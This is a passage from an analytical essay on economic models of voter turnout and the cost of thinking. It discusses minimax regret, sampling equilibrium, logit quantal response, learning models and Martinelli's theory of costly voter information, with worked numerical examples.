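The same reasoning can explain status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one already has. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) takes up a point made by the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser, that choosing to analyse one's options carefully is itself a decision. Someone who is fairly happy with her current plan may reasonably decide that the analysis isn't worth the effort, while someone who has yet to enrol is more likely to go through with it. For elections, this suggests that first-time voters should think harder about whether to vote than people who have voted ten times. In the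 paper, the cost of starting the analysis can also rise with the number of alternatives. That would matter more for choosing among eight candidates than for deciding whether to vote, which involves only two alternatives.

A voting habit can begin as a deliberate decision. One argument from online debates about voting concerns three policies: always vote, never vote, or work out each time whether the election is worth it. Someone who follows the third has to make a calculation at every election and saves only an occasional short trip, even though that policy looks the most rational. Spending a quarter of an hour on the question before each of 15 elections would cost the British voter £37.50 over her lifetime. Thinking it through once and adopting a rule would cost her £2.50, or 17 pence per election. Provided that D and C don't vary much between elections, the rule will almost always give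 the same answer as the calculation.

People who make this argument often add that a habitual voter sets an example to her friends, though others say their friends are too settled in their views to be influenced. A more serious reply is that finding out who the candidates are and what they would do takes far more work than deciding *whether* to vote, including in local elections, where one vote has a reasonable chance of mattering. A habit of voting removes the assessment cost but leaves the information and decision costs, unless the voter also habitually votes for the same party.

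The argument is also neutral between voting and staying at home. Following a fixed rule can take less effort than calculating each time, but whether that rule is to vote or to abstain still depends on whether v is positive on average.

### Deciding whether to think

The rule "think if it is worth more than k" itself takes thought to apply. The American voter had to assign probabilities to the possible values of v and do some arithmetic before she knew that thinking was worth $1.20. If that took effort, she should first have asked whether the effort was worthwhile, which would have taken more effort, and so on without end. The statistician Leonard Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as something a person decides to do would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

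Conlisk (1996) quotes Savage's remark in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a survey of economic models of people with limited powers of reasoning. The usual problem in economics is to find the best action. Conlisk considers a second problem, which is how much effort to put into finding it. A person who makes no effort uses a rule of thumb, and as she makes more, her choice tends to move closer to the best one. If the effort is very burdensome, she sticks with the rule of thumb.

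But the second problem is often harder than the first, so there is little reason to expect someone who can't solve the first to solve the second. Including the cost of solving the second creates a third problem, which has its own cost. Conlisk advises economists to stop at the second, because asking how much to think about how much to think seems "overly convoluted", but admits that this may be just a convenient compromise. The economist Leif Johansen, whom Conlisk quotes, thought that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds".

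Chaves reports a better defence from another of Conlisk's papers, which is that people rarely meet any particular problem but constantly decide how much to think about things, so they may well be good at deciding that. This seems to fit voting, since elections come every few years but a voter decides every day whether something is worth worrying about. Still, practice helps most when people find out how they did, and someone who stays at home without thinking about it never learns whether she should have voted.

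In the voting example, the regress also soon stops being worthwhile. Suppose the American voter thinks working out v is equally likely to take five minutes, at a cost of 83 cents, or fifteen, at a cost of $2.50. Thinking would leave her either 37 cents better off or $1.30 worse off. The formula for the value of thinking applies again, with these amounts in place of v. Finding out how long working out v would take is worth half of 37 cents, or about 18 cents, which pays for one minute of her time. That leaves little for a third round. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, makes the general point that each further level of deliberation costs much more than the last and soon brings less benefit.

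This is a practical answer, and theorists also wanted a logical one. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers a person choosing between $100 and a bet that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She has all the information she needs but can't see what it implies. Besides choosing immediately, she could run a calculation, look for an approximation, or buy a book of algorithms. She may be unsure how well any of these would work, and any ways of finding out would be further options.

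Lipman shows that this list of options can be completed, so that it already includes every way of resolving the person's doubts about the list, although the proof may have to extend the list infinitely many times and then keep going. The economist does this construction, and the person only takes whichever option on the completed list seems best to her.

This keeps the theory consistent, but it explains very little about turnout. If a voter's impression is that thinking about the election would be a waste of time, then not thinking is her best option, and the model doesn't explain where she got that impression. Thorstad also doubts that real people face a problem with infinitely many layers.

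Another proposal, from the philosopher Jon Elster, is to stop at some level and do something good enough. Thorstad objects that a person still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to consider her options, which can take as much deliberation as anything else. Thorstad instead judges each level separately. People face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate about the rest, and being right at one level doesn't make them right at another. A woman who stays at home from habit, when voting would have been worth $2 to her, makes a mistake about voting, but if thinking would have cost her more than it was worth, she is right not to think. That seems a fair description, and it separates two claims that people conflate when they call voters or non-voters rational.

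*Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) identifies the properties a person's reasoning must have for an outside observer to be able to describe her as stopping when the next step would cost more than it is worth. An earlier version of the paper calls these properties "weak and intuitive", which suggests that the description fits a large class of problems. This is another *as if* claim, about thinking rather than voting, so it doesn't require her to calculate the value of the next step. The description doesn't fit some people, such as those who think worse when more is at stake, or who avoid thinking for its own sake.

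Alaoui and Penta also apply the model to games, where each further step of reasoning takes account of how other people reason. Turnout is an awkward case for the model because a voter's decision depends on whether she stops after an odd or an even number of steps. If she starts by assuming that everybody will vote, she should stay at home. If she then supposes that everyone else has reasoned the same way, she should vote. After one more step, she should stay at home again. Extra effort doesn't make her decision more accurate, and a small change in the cost of thinking could reverse it.

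### Games in which players pay to compute

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, add the cost of thinking to game theory. Their players choose computer programs (formally, Turing machines) to make their moves, instead of choosing the moves directly. A player's payoff depends on the moves and on the complexity of the programs, which can represent running time, memory, or the trouble of switching from a familiar strategy to a new one.

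In their first example, a single player sees a large odd number and is asked whether it is prime. She earns $2 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and earns $1 for declining to answer. Under ordinary game theory, she should work out the answer, however long the number is. If the effort of computing counts against her payoff, she should decline when the number is long enough. Staying with a default at election time is a similar choice, except that a voter loses far less than $1,000 by getting the answer wrong.

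With two players, counting the effort of computation can leave a game with no equilibrium. When effort isn't counted, the only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose at random, with equal chances. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 unit from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 units for one that randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move will do at least as well on average as randomising, and with a smaller deduction, so neither player randomises. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so that isn't an equilibrium either.

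A very small election can have the same problem. Suppose one woman supports the left candidate and two men support the right, a coin toss settles ties, and voting costs each of them less than half of what winning is worth.

- If all three vote, her vote is wasted, and she should stay at home.
- If she stays at home, the men need only one vote between them, so one of them should stay at home too.
- She can then force a tie by voting.
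- If she does, the absent man should vote and break the tie, which brings all three back to the polls.

If neither man votes, each would gain by voting, so that isn't stable either. In Palfrey and Rosenthal's theory, some voters would choose at random, which makes sense only if voting and staying at home are worth exactly the same to them. If randomising takes any extra effort, they will prefer simply to vote or simply to stay at home, and the equilibrium disappears.

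Not every equilibrium is this fragile. In Palfrey and Rosenthal's example with two teams of three, the equilibrium in which all six vote would survive, though the ones in which some people randomise would not. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, such as when randomising is free. In elections where people don't know each other's costs, a voter doesn't need to randomise and can follow a fixed rule, such as voting if the trip takes less than 20 minutes.

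She would still have to work out the right number of minutes, and Halpern and Pass leave that effort out of their model. They assume that players already know which program is best, from experience or analysis, and count only the effort of running it. This assumption makes sense for someone who plays the same game often, but it is less convincing for a voter who has never seen a close election. It also means that their model stops the regress after one step, much as Conlisk recommends.

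Halpern and Pass also acknowledge that their framework can explain too much. One can make almost any strategy the best choice by assigning high enough computing costs to all the others. The duty term has the same weakness. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be imperfect because switching is a nuisance. That is plausible, but a turnout model that relied on it would need evidence of the size of the nuisance besides the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

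Chaves applies the default model to a game between two firms that make the same product. Each can produce a default quantity without thinking, or make the effort to work out the most profitable quantity given what the other does. When thinking takes little effort, both firms think, and when it takes a lot, neither does. In between, there can be an equilibrium in which only one firm thinks, even though the firms are identical. If the default quantity is high, the firm that doesn't think produces a lot, and its rival works out that it should produce little. The rival's low output brings the first firm's most profitable quantity closer to the default, so the first firm has less reason to think.

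Voters could affect each other in a similar way, whether or not they support the same side. If most people vote from habit, P is tiny and nobody has much reason to estimate it. P is larger when most people stay at home from habit, and a few people might then benefit from noticing. In an electorate of millions, this effect would be very small unless habitual turnout were close to zero.

### No turnout model charges voters for estimating P

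No published model of turnout appears to include the effort of computing P, or of any other part of deciding whether to vote. The components for one exist: Halpern and Pass have a framework general enough to include elections, and Chaves models a default and a penalty for departing from it. Chaves's thesis even includes a chapter on turnout, but its voters mistakenly believe that some of their party's other supporters will decide as they do, and the chapter's model leaves out the effort of thinking.

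One possible reason is that the result would be uninteresting. If voters are self-interested and the electorate is large, the model implies that P is not worth estimating and that turnout depends on D, C and habit.

A model with an assessment cost would also be hard to test. A woman who votes at every election because she never reconsiders looks like a woman with a strong sense of duty, and a habitual non-voter looks like someone who finds the trip too much trouble. The experiments in which polls changed people's beliefs about closeness but not their turnout don't help to distinguish these explanations. A poll that adds a fraction of a penny to PB gives nobody a reason to reconsider or to vote, so the model makes the same prediction with or without an assessment cost.

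A laboratory experiment could separate them. In Duffy and Tavits's token game, players had to work out only P. Before each round, an experimenter could offer to sell them a good estimate of P, at varying prices. A player who could have worked out P herself would pay no more than k for the estimate, and no player should pay more than it is worth to her. So if players refused a price well below the estimate's value, that would suggest that they found P easy to work out or had no interest in it at all.

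## Models in which voters use shortcuts instead of exact probabilities

No turnout model includes the effort of estimating P, but in several models voters don't need to estimate it. Depending on the model, they ignore probabilities, ask a few acquaintances, or repeat whatever worked last time. Theorists also built such models to explain high turnout. If voters know P accurately, hardly anyone in a large electorate should vote unless D is at least as large as C. A shortcut that exaggerates the importance of a single vote can produce high turnout without a duty term.

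### Avoiding the worst regret

Ferejohn and Fiorina (1974), in *The Paradox of Not Voting*, proposed the minimax regret rule, which needs no probabilities. They took it from Savage, the statistician who worried about an endless regress of calculation. *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?*, a reply to their article, defines the regret of an action as the gap between its payoff and the best payoff the person could have got had she known what would happen. A voter who follows the rule works out the largest regret each action could bring her and chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

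Suppose a coin toss settles ties. If the British voter goes to the polls and her vote changes nothing, she regrets the £5 trip. If she stays at home and her vote would have mattered, it would have turned a defeat into a tie or a tie into a victory. Either is worth half of her £10,000, so after subtracting the trip she regrets losing £4,995. She therefore votes. In general, a person votes if C is less than B/2 − C, or

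C < B/4

This makes the assessment very easy, because she only has to judge roughly whether B is more than four times C. But the rule predicts that nearly everyone with a preference will vote, however large the electorate or lopsided the race. Ferejohn and Fiorina thought that few people apart from the severely disabled and the indifferent would find voting too burdensome. Yet in the House races that Berry and colleagues studied, about 30% of registered voters did not vote.

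The usual objection to the minimax regret rule is that it makes people guard against very unlikely events, because it gives a one-vote defeat as much weight as a landslide. If a voter also considers that a car might kill her on the way to the polls, her worst regret from voting becomes far larger than a lost election, and under the rule she should stay home. Her decision then depends on which remote possibilities she thinks of. The rule also implies that, in an American state that allows write-in votes, anyone who badly wants to be president should write in her own name, in case she would otherwise lose by one vote.

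Beck (1975), in *The Paradox of Minimax Regret*, objected that voters know something about the probabilities, even if not exactly. Assuming complete ignorance is no more realistic than assuming perfect knowledge. Doing without probabilities also doesn't guarantee high turnout. Under maximin, another well-known rule that ignores them, voters choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of voting is to lose and be £5 poorer, while the worst outcome of staying at home is only to lose, so a maximin voter never votes. Ferejohn and Fiorina acknowledge this in a footnote, and their own model predicts high turnout because it focuses on regret.

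Some survey evidence supports the rule. *An Empirical Examination of the Minimax Hypothesis* (1989) reports that over a third of respondents sometimes worried that their favourite might lose if they abstained, and that these people were more likely to say they had voted in 1984. But someone who overestimates P would have the same worry, and someone with a strong sense of duty might too. Blais, Young and colleagues tested the rule on Canadian students in 1995 and found that regret did little to explain turnout once they allowed for duty and the other terms of the calculus.

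### Asking a few people

A voter can also avoid the calculation by asking a few acquaintances how they will vote. Suppose she asks four people to choose between two candidates, in an evenly divided electorate where everyone votes. Six of the 16 equally likely sequences of answers give each candidate two votes, so she sees a tie 37.5% of the time. If one candidate has 60% support, she still sees a tie 35% of the time, although a tie among a million voters would then be practically impossible. Four people can divide in only five ways, so an even split is common. If she treats her four acquaintances as a forecast of the whole election, she will often conclude that her vote is decisive.

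*Sampling equilibrium, with an application to strategic voting* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2003) models people who each learn what a few others intend to do, mistakenly assume that the whole electorate will divide in the same way, and vote only if their sample is tied. A sample can include people who intend to stay at home, and it counts as tied if nobody in it intends to vote. In equilibrium, the share of people who see a tie equals the share who vote.

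With a sample of two in an evenly divided electorate, turnout v must satisfy

v = ½v² + (1 − v)²

The first term is the chance that both people vote and disagree, and the second is the chance that neither votes. The solution is a turnout of 42%. If everyone supports the same candidate, turnout is still 38%, because some people happen to ask two non-voters. With a sample of three, turnout is 38% in the evenly divided electorate and 32% in the unanimous one.

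The size of the electorate doesn't appear in the equation, so the model predicts the same turnout in a village as in a country. But predicted turnout falls when voters put more effort into their estimate by taking a larger sample. In an evenly divided electorate, extending the calculation to samples of four gives a turnout of 34%, and extending it to samples of a hundred gives about 12%.

Osborne and Rubinstein used samples of two and three partly because a person with a larger sample would be unlikely to require an exact tie before voting. They also point out that people tend to know others who share their views, which would make ties rarer than in the model. Another weakness is that the model ignores the cost of voting, so anyone who sees a tie votes, however long the queue is.

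### Guessing P from the expected margin

Two recent papers, Ghalme and Meir (2024), *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, and Meir and Ghalme (2025), *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, reintroduce the cost of voting. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem, if each person is more likely than not to support the better of two candidates and everyone votes, a majority vote in a large electorate is almost certain to elect that candidate. Ghalme and Meir ask whether this still holds when people can abstain, using "better" to mean more popular.

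Each person abstains if her net cost of voting, C − D, is a larger fraction of B than her guess at P. Everyone makes the same guess, based only on the expected number of voters and the expected margin between the candidates. In equilibrium, the actual number of voters and margin match what people expected, but their guess at P can still be badly wrong.

If people's guess at P shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, even when they expect a tie, only those with practically no net cost vote in a large electorate. True P shrinks in this way, but a guess based on four acquaintances stays at 37.5% in an even race of any size. Meir and Ghalme study guesses that stay high in an even race but fall towards zero in a large electorate when one side is ahead. Such guesses produce additional equilibria in which turnout is substantial and the race is almost tied.

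Here is an invented example with a million people. The popular candidate has 600,000 supporters, whose net costs are spread evenly between zero and B. The rival has 400,000, of whom 300,000 have no net cost and vote whatever happens, while the costs of the other 100,000 are spread in the same way. If everyone whose net cost is below 60% of B votes, each candidate gets 360,000 votes and turnout is 72%. Let people guess P with one of Meir and Ghalme's formulas:

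guess = 1/(margin × √n)

where the margin is a share of the votes cast and n is the number of voters. There is then an equilibrium very close to this dead heat, with the popular candidate expected to win by about 1,400 votes. The lead typically varies by about 850 votes by chance, so the popular candidate wins about 95% of the time. Meir and Ghalme get the same figure for a dead heat at 60% of B, and it doesn't approach 100% however large the electorate becomes.

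Whether the popular candidate is certain to win depends on the formula. More generally, let the guess be 1/(marginᵅ × nᵝ). The popular candidate's lead can grow only until the guess is too low to bring out the voters with the highest costs. If α is greater than 2β, the lead becomes much larger than chance variation and Condorcet's conclusion holds. If α is less than 2β, the lead is too small to matter and the election is effectively a coin toss. Meir and Ghalme print these inequalities in reverse, but their expression for the margin implies this version, and in their simulations the popular candidate's chances rise with α. In the example, where β is ½, raising α from 1 to 2 increases the lead to about 32,000 votes, and lowering it to ½ reduces the lead to about three.

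The example has a second stable equilibrium, in which almost nobody votes except the less popular candidate's 300,000 committed supporters. That candidate then wins easily on a turnout of 30%. The model doesn't determine which of the two equilibria will occur.

The weak point is how likely people must think they are to cast the deciding vote. In an election with a million voters, someone whose net cost is 60% of B votes only if she thinks her vote has a 60% chance of deciding the result. Chaves reproduces a survey from the 1993 Canadian federal election in which more than half of respondents put their chance of casting the deciding vote at 1 in 10 million or less, and only about 5% put it at 1 in 1,000 or more. The British voter, with a cost of £5 and a benefit of £10,000, would only need to think the chance was 1 in 2,000. That is easier to believe, but if the equilibrium occurs at costs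 that low, the popular candidate's chance of winning rises from 95% to almost 100%.

### Voting with errors

People may also estimate P correctly and then fail to act on it consistently. In a quantal response equilibrium, a person is more likely to choose an action the more it is worth to her, but she sometimes chooses the worse one. Everyone allows for everyone else's errors. In the most common version, called logit,

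chance of voting = 1/(1 + e^(λ(C − PB)))

where λ measures how precisely people respond to what is at stake. If λ is zero they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost never make a mistake.

Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation*, tested this in laboratory elections. Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, describe the set-up and reanalyse 1,500 of the elections. Groups of 9, 27 or 51 people were split into a smaller and a larger party. Everyone in the winning party earned a prize, and in a tie everyone earned half the prize. Before each election, each person learned her cost of voting, a random amount between zero and 55% of the prize.

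The table compares turnout with two predictions that follow from the rules of the game. One is the exact equilibrium, in which nobody makes mistakes. The other is minimax regret, in which each person votes if their cost of voting is below a quarter of the prize.

| Voters (party sizes) | Turnout | Exact equilibrium | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (4 and 5) | 47% | 46% | 45% |
| 9 (3 and 6) | 41% | 39% | 45% |
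| 27 (13 and 14) | 37% | 30% | 45% |
| 27 (9 and 18) | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| 51 (25 and 26) | 38% | 24% | 45% |
| 51 (17 and 34) | 29% | 18% | 45% |

Turnout was higher in close elections and generally lower in larger groups, as the exact equilibrium predicts. Members of the smaller party also voted at a higher rate than their opponents, for example 38% against 28% when the parties had 9 and 18 members. Minimax regret predicts none of these patterns, though it predicts turnout well for groups of nine. The exact equilibrium, however, increasingly underestimates turnout as the groups grow.

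Allowing for voters' errors removes most of the difference between predicted and actual turnout. Merlo and Palfrey's logit version, which includes these errors, predicts turnout of 44%, 35% and 32% for groups of 9, 27 and 51, and the actual averages were 44%, 34% and 33%. Levine and Palfrey add that the logit version can account for substantial turnout in very large elections.

The model predicts turnout in large electorates mainly because it allows for voters' errors. Merlo and Palfrey estimate λ at about 4 when the prize counts as 1. With that estimate and P at zero, the formula predicts that people with no voting cost vote half the time and people with the highest cost vote about 10% of the time. An electorate of millions with these costs would have an average turnout of about 27%, even if nobody's vote could matter. Without a duty term, turnout could not exceed 50% in this case, because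 a person who gains nothing from voting is at best indifferent.

These voters also save no effort, even though their decisions are imperfect. The model assumes they know P exactly, and to calculate it they would have to allow for everyone else's errors, which is harder than calculating it for voters who make none.

In *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, Kuo and Wang (2013) repeated the nine-person version and found significantly higher turnout, which logit errors only partly explained. They asked each player for the highest cost at which she would vote, so they could follow changes from round to round. Players responded strongly to whether past votes had been decisive, which looks more like learning from experience than making a fresh calculation with random mistakes.

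### Learning from the last election

Bendor, Diermeier and Ting (2003) took this idea much further in *A Behavioral Model of Turnout*. The citizens in their model never think about P. Each has some probability of voting and a standard for what counts as a satisfactory result. Whether a citizen votes or stays home, she becomes more likely to repeat what she did if the result satisfies her, and less likely if it disappoints her. Her standard also rises or falls with experience.

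Losing keeps turnout up because a person who stayed home and saw her party lose becomes dissatisfied with staying home, and so more likely to vote, even though her vote would not have changed the result. In the simulations, roughly half of a large electorate votes.

The usual formula for adjusting the probability of voting pulls people towards the middle. If each adjustment covers a tenth of the distance to 100% or to zero, someone who votes 90% of the time rises to 91% after a satisfactory vote but falls to 81% after a disappointing one. The model therefore predicts an electorate of people who vote in some elections and skip others. It does not easily produce people who always vote or never vote, and those are the habits that make thinking unnecessary. Of these models, it still comes closest to explaining how voters save effort, because its citizens need to remember only what they did and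 how they felt about the result.

### Expecting others to follow

In the turnout chapter of Chaves's thesis, written with Susana Peralta, the shortcut is each voter's belief that a certain share of her party's supporters will do whatever she does, whether that is voting or staying at home. She votes if she thinks their combined choice would change the result. The share varies from voter to voter, and the electorate is so large that a single vote has no real effect.

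If two parties are of equal size and the imagined shares are spread evenly between zero and one, there is an equilibrium in which 75.5% of the first party and 57% of the second vote, for an overall turnout of 66%. A supporter of the winning party who imagines a share of 24.5% believes that if she stayed at home, her party's turnout would drop from 75.5% to 57% and it would only tie. She is just willing to vote, and supporters who imagine a smaller share stay at home. In the losing party, the cutoff is 43%. In a mirror-image equilibrium, the second party wins. If the parties differ in size, the smaller one can still win if it is at least 87.9% as large as the other.

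These turnout figures are much more realistic than those of most models with an accurate P. But the belief that produces them is an assumption, and the evidence that voters hold it is ambiguous. Chaves cites a Canadian survey in which 94% agreed that their own vote might not count for much, but that if everyone who thought like them voted, it could make a big difference. This statement is true, and a person can agree with it without believing that anyone will copy her.

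### Would saving effort lead to these shortcuts?

All these models assume a shortcut and derive its consequences. None of them shows that a person who found the calculation burdensome would choose that shortcut over others.

Several of these shortcuts would be hard to justify as ways of saving mental effort. A British voter with no sense of duty who follows minimax regret pays £5 at every election for a negligible chance of changing the result. Staying at home every time would save her both the thinking and the £5. Asking four people how they will vote takes longer than remembering that the electorate is large, and gives a worse estimate of P. Treating P as zero and comparing D with C takes very little effort, and for a self-interested person in a national election it is nearly always right. The wish to save effort explains why people don't calculate P, but it doesn't explain why they would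 overestimate it, and several of these models rely on overestimates to explain why people vote.

The models also don't explain how much effort voters put into deciding. In the sampling model, turnout in an evenly divided electorate falls from 42% to 12% as the sample grows from two people to a hundred, so a theory of turnout needs to explain why people stop at two. In the logit model, researchers estimate λ from the data. If people made errors because they were reluctant to think, they should make fewer when the prize is larger relative to the effort or the problem is easier, and the model would have to specify how many fewer.

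Shortcuts make more sense when there are many candidates. Tsang, Salehi-Abari and Larson (2018), in *Boundedly Rational Voters in Large(r) Networks*, estimate how much computation they save. Their simulated voters choose among several candidates after seeing how their contacts in a social network vote. The paper's rough upper limit on the number of cases a fully rational voter has to consider doesn't grow with the electorate when there are two candidates, but with four it grows with the square of the number of voters. Considering only the leading candidates, or imagining a few possible ties instead of all of them, reduces the computation by up to a factor of a hundred and leads to similar behaviour. This is a good argument for using shortcuts to choose a candidate, but a much weaker one for using them to decide whether to vote in a two-candidate race. The simulated voters also don't decide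 whether the saved computation is worth the loss of accuracy.

A model that predicts well doesn't have to explain where its shortcut comes from. Ferejohn and Fiorina claimed only that people behave *as if* they followed minimax regret, so it is fair to judge their model by its predictions. It predicts poorly in Levine and Palfrey's larger elections, while the logit model does well.

But a good fit to turnout is weak evidence for a model. Merlo and Palfrey fitted four models with logit errors to the same elections. In the first, people vote to change the result. In the second they also care about the rest of their party, and in the third they also get some satisfaction from voting itself. In the fourth they follow whatever rule would be best for their party if all its members followed it. All four reproduced the average turnout of 37%. Merlo and Palfrey also used each model to estimate the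 highest possible cost of voting from turnout alone, and compared the estimates with the true figure, 0.55 of the prize. The first two models gave 0.57 and 0.59, the third gave 0.84 with a wide margin of error, and the fourth gave 5.90.

The difference matters when someone uses the models to predict the effect of a change. In the first three, raising turnout by ten percentage points requires paying each voter 0.13 of the prize. In the fourth, it requires 1.43 of the prize, eleven times as much.

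The corresponding change for mental effort would be to make P easier to estimate. People who use a shortcut only to avoid calculating P should abandon it when given a free and trustworthy estimate. Someone who really follows minimax regret would ignore the estimate, and so would a citizen in Bendor, Diermeier and Ting's model.

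## Paying to find out which candidate is better

Besides estimating P, the chance that one vote decides the election, a voter has to choose a candidate. Economists have modelled the effort of choosing much more fully than the effort of estimating P. In most of their models everybody votes, but the amount of effort people put into judging well beforehand varies.

Downs expected voters to put very little effort into finding out which candidate is better. A voter who studies the candidates bears the whole burden herself, but her better judgement matters only if her vote is decisive, and even then everyone with the same interests shares the benefit. She gets good government without any effort if other voters are well informed, and she can't make up for them if they aren't. Downs concluded that, "as in all cases of indivisible benefits, the individual is motivated to shirk" (quoted by the economics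 blog Cafe Hayek, 2017). He thought that because everyone shirks, elections do not reflect the true consent of the governed.

The economist Gordon Tullock developed the argument in a 1967 book, *Toward a Mathematics of Politics*. Later writers usually report his version of the calculus as having two extra terms, one for the accuracy of the voter's judgement and one for the cost of information. With A for accuracy, a vote is then worth

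PBA − information cost − direct cost

A is 1 for someone certain to pick the better candidate and zero for someone who tosses a coin. A voter who is right 60% of the time helps herself in 60% of cases and harms herself in 40%, so her A is 0.2. PB was 0.06 pence for the British voter with the published estimate of P, and an A of 0.2 reduces it to about 0.01 pence. Becoming certain would gain her less than 0.05 pence. In his introduction to Tullock's *The Economics of Politics* (2005), the editor Charles Rowley argues that because politicians know voters are rationally ignorant, they favour policies that concentrate benefits on identifiable minorities and spread the costs where few people will notice them.

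### Buying a little accuracy

*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003) presents a model that determines how much a voter will learn and how badly an election goes wrong if everybody learns very little. Downs's argument and Tullock's formula leave both undetermined. The model became standard after its publication in 2006.

There are two candidates and 2n + 1 voters. A fraction ε of the voters are partisans of one candidate, and an equal fraction are partisans of the other. The rest are moderates, who each gain r if the better candidate wins instead of the worse one. They don't know which candidate is better, and at the start both are equally likely to be. Each moderate can buy a private hint, which Martinelli calls a signal. She chooses x, and the signal is correct with probability ½ + x and costs her C(x). If x is zero, the signal is no better than a coin toss,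 and if x is ½, it is always right. Everyone then votes, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

To choose x, a moderate reasons as follows.

1. Her vote matters only if the other 2n people split evenly. If they have all chosen the same x, the chance of that is

   P = [(2n)!/(n!n!)] × [¼ − (1 − 2ε)²x²]ⁿ

2. If she becomes one percentage point more likely to vote correctly, she gains r in one percent of the cases where her vote is decisive. The marginal benefit of accuracy is therefore P times r.
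3. She keeps buying accuracy until the marginal benefit has fallen to the marginal cost, C′(x):

   Pr = C′(x)

When other voters are better informed, their votes lean more towards the better candidate and P becomes smaller. The marginal cost rises with x, so only one value of x can satisfy the equation when everybody chooses it.

P and x both approach zero as the electorate grows. Martinelli's first theorem thus confirms that individual voters in a large electorate learn almost nothing. Martinelli distinguishes this from a stronger claim often attached to it, that the election is then no better than a coin toss at finding the right candidate. Whether the stronger claim follows depends on how much effort the first small gain in accuracy takes.

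Suppose the stakes are the British voter's £10,000 and the first percentage point of accuracy costs £1, with fractions of a point charged at the same rate. One percentage point is worth £100 times P, the chance that her vote decides the election, so she buys some only if P is above 1 in 100. Even if everyone else votes by tossing a coin, P is lower than that in any electorate of more than about 6,400 people, so nobody learns anything and the better candidate wins half the time.

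If the marginal cost of accuracy starts at zero, a small enough amount costs almost nothing, so every moderate acquires a little, however large the electorate. Martinelli's second theorem shows that the result of a very large election then depends on how quickly the marginal cost rises. The table applies the model to a million voters with almost no partisans. The costs are fractions of the stakes, and the second column converts one of them into money for stakes of £10,000.

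| C(x) | Cost of being right 51% of the time | How often each voter is right | Better candidate wins | In an ever larger electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + x² | £101 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| x^1.5 | £10 | 50.00003% | 50.02% | approaches 50% |
| x² | £1 | 50.03% | 74% | stays near 74% |
| x³ | 1p | 50.15% | 99.9% | approaches 100% |

### Why voters who know almost nothing can choose well

If C(x) is x² and r is 1, the marginal cost is 2x, so each voter sets 2x equal to P. In the solution, P is about 1 in 1,550 and x is about 0.0003, which is so little information that each voter is practically guessing.

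Although each of the million voters is barely better than chance at picking the better candidate, together they are considerably better. If they all guessed, the better candidate would get 500,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 500. Their slight edge over guessing raises that average by about 320 votes, to 0.65 standard deviations above a tie. Under a normal distribution, the better candidate then wins 74% of the time.

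With four million voters, P is half as large and each voter acquires half as much accuracy. The better candidate's expected advantage doubles, to about 650 votes, but so does the standard deviation, so the chance of winning is still 74%. Heese (2022), in *The Equilibrium Coordination Problem in Elections with Costly Information*, describes this as a "horse-race" between the number of voters and the information each one has. When C(x) is x², the two effects cancel out. When C(x) is x³, accuracy falls slowly enough that the added voters outweigh the loss, and the better candidate's chance of winning rises as the electorate grows.

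This does answer Downs, but a single person choosing alone would do better than 74%. With the same costs and stakes, that person would find it worthwhile to learn everything and would always be right. A million people do worse because each leaves the work to the others. In money terms, each spends a tenth of a penny on judging the candidates, or about £1,000 in total. If each spent a whole penny, x would be 0.001, and the better candidate would win 98% of the time. That improvement is worth more than £2,000 to each voter, yet no individual has a reason to pay the extra 0.9 pence. As Heese points out, voters would learn the right amount if each multiplied the benefit of a decisive vote by the number of people who share it.

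The model also predicts much closer elections than most real ones. Martinelli's third theorem is that large elections in which people learn anything are almost always very close, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to learn. In the example, the expected margin is less than a tenth of a percentage point. This holds even when one side has more partisans. If 30% of voters always support the left and 20% always support the right, then in equilibrium a fifth of the moderates vote for the right without learning anything, which makes the two sides equal. The remaining moderates then decide the election with their hints. To offset the left's advantage this way, real moderates would have to know how many partisans each side has.

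### Less than a second of thought

With stakes of £10,000, the example's cost function has a plausible shape for larger amounts of effort. At £10 an hour, being right 60% of the time takes ten hours of work, and being right 51% of the time six minutes. But in equilibrium, voters choose a tenth of a penny's worth of effort, or four tenths of a second.

A voter can't learn anything from a manifesto in four tenths of a second. Thinking probably takes some time to start, such as the time needed to recall who the candidates are, and even a tiny delay is enough to overturn the result. If nobody else is learning, the most a voter can gain from learning, after subtracting its cost, is about 0.16 pence. A one-second delay would cost 0.28 pence, so nobody would begin, and the better candidate would be no more likely to win than the other.

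Martinelli's defence is that people come across political information all the time without looking for it, so C might simply be the effort of "paying a little attention". Small amounts of accuracy could well then take almost no effort. If people took in some of the information with no effort, the case for elections would be stronger still, because a million voters who were each right 51% of the time would be practically certain to elect the better candidate. The disagreement with Downs is then about whether people absorb free information, and if he was right that they often don't give it even the first second of attention, the rest of the theory hardly matters.

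### Learning because others learn

In Martinelli's main model, voters begin with no reason to prefer either candidate. Heese's *On Political Information and Culture* studies voters who do have one, for instance because the left candidate has a three-in-four chance of being better. Some of them then vote for the left candidate without learning anything more, while others buy a hint about which candidate is better and follow it.

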